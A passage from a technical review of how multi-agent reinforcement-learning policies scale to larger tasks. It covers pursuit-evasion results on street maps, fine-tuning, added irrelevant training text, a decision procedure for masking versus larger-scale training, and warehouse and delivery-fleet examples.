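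For each network, an exact algorithm first computed strong play for both sides. The computed evader served as the opponent in training, which stopped the policy from learning tricks that work only against a weak opponent. The computed pursuers served as a guide. The training loss was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\beta \log \pi(a^* \mid s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $a^*$ is the computed pursuers' action and $a$ is an action drawn from the policy. The first term rewards imitation, the second rewards randomness and the third favours actions with a high expected return. Policies trained without the imitation term learned more slowly, and policies trained by imitation alone did worse.

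The researchers tested the trained policy on real street layouts, then on larger versions of eight of them, without fine-tuning. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the computed evader.

| Location | Nodes in original | Nodes in larger version | Success on original | Success on larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown map | 206 | 907 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Times Square | 171 | 768 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
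| Sydney Opera House | 183 | 1,074 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Eiffel Tower | 202 | 616 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Big Ben | 192 | 675 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 201 | 892 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Sagrada Familia | 231 | 899 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| The Bund | 200 | 952 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The average success rate fell only from 0.81 to 0.77 on networks with three to six times as many nodes. But on these larger networks, Lu and colleagues counted a capture when a pursuer got within two links of the evader, instead of one. The larger networks had twice the resolution, so two links covered roughly the same real distance as one link on the original networks. This kept the real-world task similar, but the results do not show how the policy would do on the larger networks if a pursuer still had to get within one link.

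The policy has a full view of the game, so this is good evidence that a policy can handle larger maps without a mask. However, the test always used two pursuers and one evader, so it did not involve crowding. Performance also depended on giving the policy the shortest-path distance from every node to each agent. When the researchers used map coordinates instead, performance on unseen maps dropped sharply, even though the training maps were just as varied.

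Training took about 50 hours on two graphics processors, based on the reported time per episode. The exact algorithm for computing the opponent's moves also becomes impractical with many pursuers, so for six pursuers, Lu and colleagues had to combine solutions for pairs of pursuers.

The number of different training tasks matters as well. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard agent without planning matched the paper's planning agent on unfamiliar tasks only when it trained on a new task in every episode. Supplying that many tasks is usually possible only in simulation. Exploring each training map more widely can also help. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2026), Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues started each training episode with pure exploration, which improved results on unseen layouts. Those layouts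 came from the same distribution as the training ones, so the study does not show whether exploration helps on larger maps.

### Brief fine-tuning at the larger size

If a developer can do some training at the larger size, a policy trained on the small task is a useful starting point. In Long and colleagues' games, agents from the smaller population started with much higher scores than agents trained from scratch, and soon reached a better final result. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit from starting with policies trained on smaller teams, for teams of up to eight.

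If agents have separate policies, a larger team also needs policies for its new members. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) selected one of the four policies that a team of four had learned and copied it to every member of teams of three to five. This lowered the reward by 7.07% in the team of four, even though the team size had not changed. The paper suggests using the copies as a starting point for retraining.

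Fine-tuning should target the situations that cause mistakes, as it did for *MAPF-GPT*. It should also include some smaller tasks, because a policy can get worse at sizes it is no longer trained on.

Brief fine-tuning does not always beat broader training. In a version of the pursuit game with exits, Lu and colleagues compared their policy with three methods that had trained on the test map. After ten minutes of fine-tuning, only one of the three matched their policy, and it did so on only one of two maps.

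*MATES* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It leaves a trained single-agent policy unchanged and learns a transformation of its observations so that the policy behaves well among other agents. Like a learned mask, the transformation could fail on crowds larger than those it was trained on.

### Do richer observations help?

One recent result seems to contradict the case for smaller views. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning in one text-based environment and tested it in three others. Training usually lowered success in the other environments, but less so when the training environment had long descriptions and required long plans. The table shows results for models first trained on example solutions. The last column is the sum of each model's ranks in the other environments, so lower is better.

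| Training environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt (failures count as 50) | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Box-pushing puzzle | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| Online shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". So they also tested the effect of longer descriptions directly, by adding irrelevant text to half of the training episodes. In a household task, for example, they mentioned a monitor showing a shopping page. The added text raised the combined success rate in the other environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33%. For one model trained on the online shop, success in the household environment was 17.8% with the added text and 10.8% without it, compared with 25.8% before this round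 of training.

This does not directly conflict with masking. Liu and colleagues tested new kinds of task, not larger ones, and they added the irrelevant text only in training. Masking is for the opposite situation, where the input contains more during use than it did in training. Both methods aim to stop irrelevant information from affecting the policy, masking by removing it and the added text by giving the policy practice at ignoring it.

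The two approaches would conflict if developers masked an agent's inputs during training and then ran it without a mask, because the agent would have had no practice at picking out relevant objects. If a policy will receive every object, it therefore makes sense to try adding distant, irrelevant objects during training. This may not be enough for very large tasks, because a policy that has learned to ignore 20 distractors can still spread its attention too thinly when there are 1,000.

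### A decision procedure

Developers can choose between restricting the view and training for larger tasks separately for each quantity that will grow. For example, they might train on the full map but restrict the number of agents each policy can see.

1. Test how local the task is. Run a conventional planner at the deployment size, first with all the information and then with only the k nearest objects. A planner has no training distribution, so any loss is due to the missing information. If the loss is small, restrict the view. If it is large, the policy needs distant information, from a full view or from one of the additions described earlier, such as a coarse map or central assignment.
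2. Work out how far each quantity will grow. If the task will only double or triple in size, training at the full size may be simplest. If the number of objects will grow a hundredfold at constant density, or the final number is unknown, a mask is the better choice. Higher density calls for more training, but not necessarily with many objects. Placing 20 targets on a map 35 metres wide gives the pursuers ten times their original density, and training there with a k = 4 mask would make crowded inputs familiar.
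3. Find out whether large-scale training is affordable by trying one stage. Double the size, fine-tune the policy and test it at twice and four times the original size. Continue as long as each doubling brings a clear improvement on still larger tasks. If learning becomes unstable, try a different curriculum before giving up on training.
4. Decide how much testing a failure justifies. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 fails, a policy needs about 3,000 test episodes without a failure. This is far fewer than training usually takes, so testing at full size may be affordable even when training is not. If it isn't, deployment should grow in small steps, with a monitor and a simple rule to fall back on.

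### A warehouse and a delivery fleet

Suppose a warehouse operator has a policy trained with about 100 robots and wants to run 10,000. Avoiding collisions depends mostly on nearby robots, and the number of robots grows a hundredfold, so the procedure favours a restricted view. Some evidence suggests that training with few robots can be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) trained a policy with at most 140 agents, which receive new goals as they finish old ones. With 16,000 agents on a map 256 cells wide, the policy completed more tasks per step than the methods it was compared with.

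That policy's performance dropped abruptly at extreme densities. The paper suggests that many agents tried to enter the same cell and the collision rules cancelled their conflicting moves. The warehouse operator should therefore train on small maps at the highest density expected, and limit how many robots can enter any one area. If a separate safety system prevents collisions, a policy failure causes delays rather than damage, and the operator can add robots gradually.

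A delivery company that wants to expand from 20 vans to 100 has a different problem, because which van should take which order depends on the whole fleet. If each van saw only its nearest orders, several might choose the same one. The road network is known and does not grow, so there is no reason to crop it. Training all the vans together could take a lot of compute, given that MAPPO failed with eight agents in a much simpler setting.

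Pezzetti and colleagues' solution is to train a policy that drives one van to any given destination, and let a central planner assign the destinations. Let $j(s,z)$ be the lowest expected cost of getting a van from position $s$ to destination $z$. For $N$ vans and $N$ destinations, they prove that the lowest possible average cost for the fleet, $J$, satisfies

$$J \le \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j\big(s_i, z_{\sigma(i)}\big),$$

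where $\sigma$ ranges over all ways of giving each van one destination. The two sides are equal if nothing is random. Otherwise the fleet may be able to do better by changing assignments as delays occur.

On a road network of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, the system was trained with 20 vehicles and run with 1 to 100 without retraining. Travel times were 15% to 21% shorter than with a rule based on shortest paths. The method assumes that vehicles affect each other's movements weakly or not at all. If 100 vans would cause queues at the depot, the company should fine-tune the driving policy in a simulation of the full fleet. A late parcel does little harm, and the company can use the shortest-path rule as a fallback.
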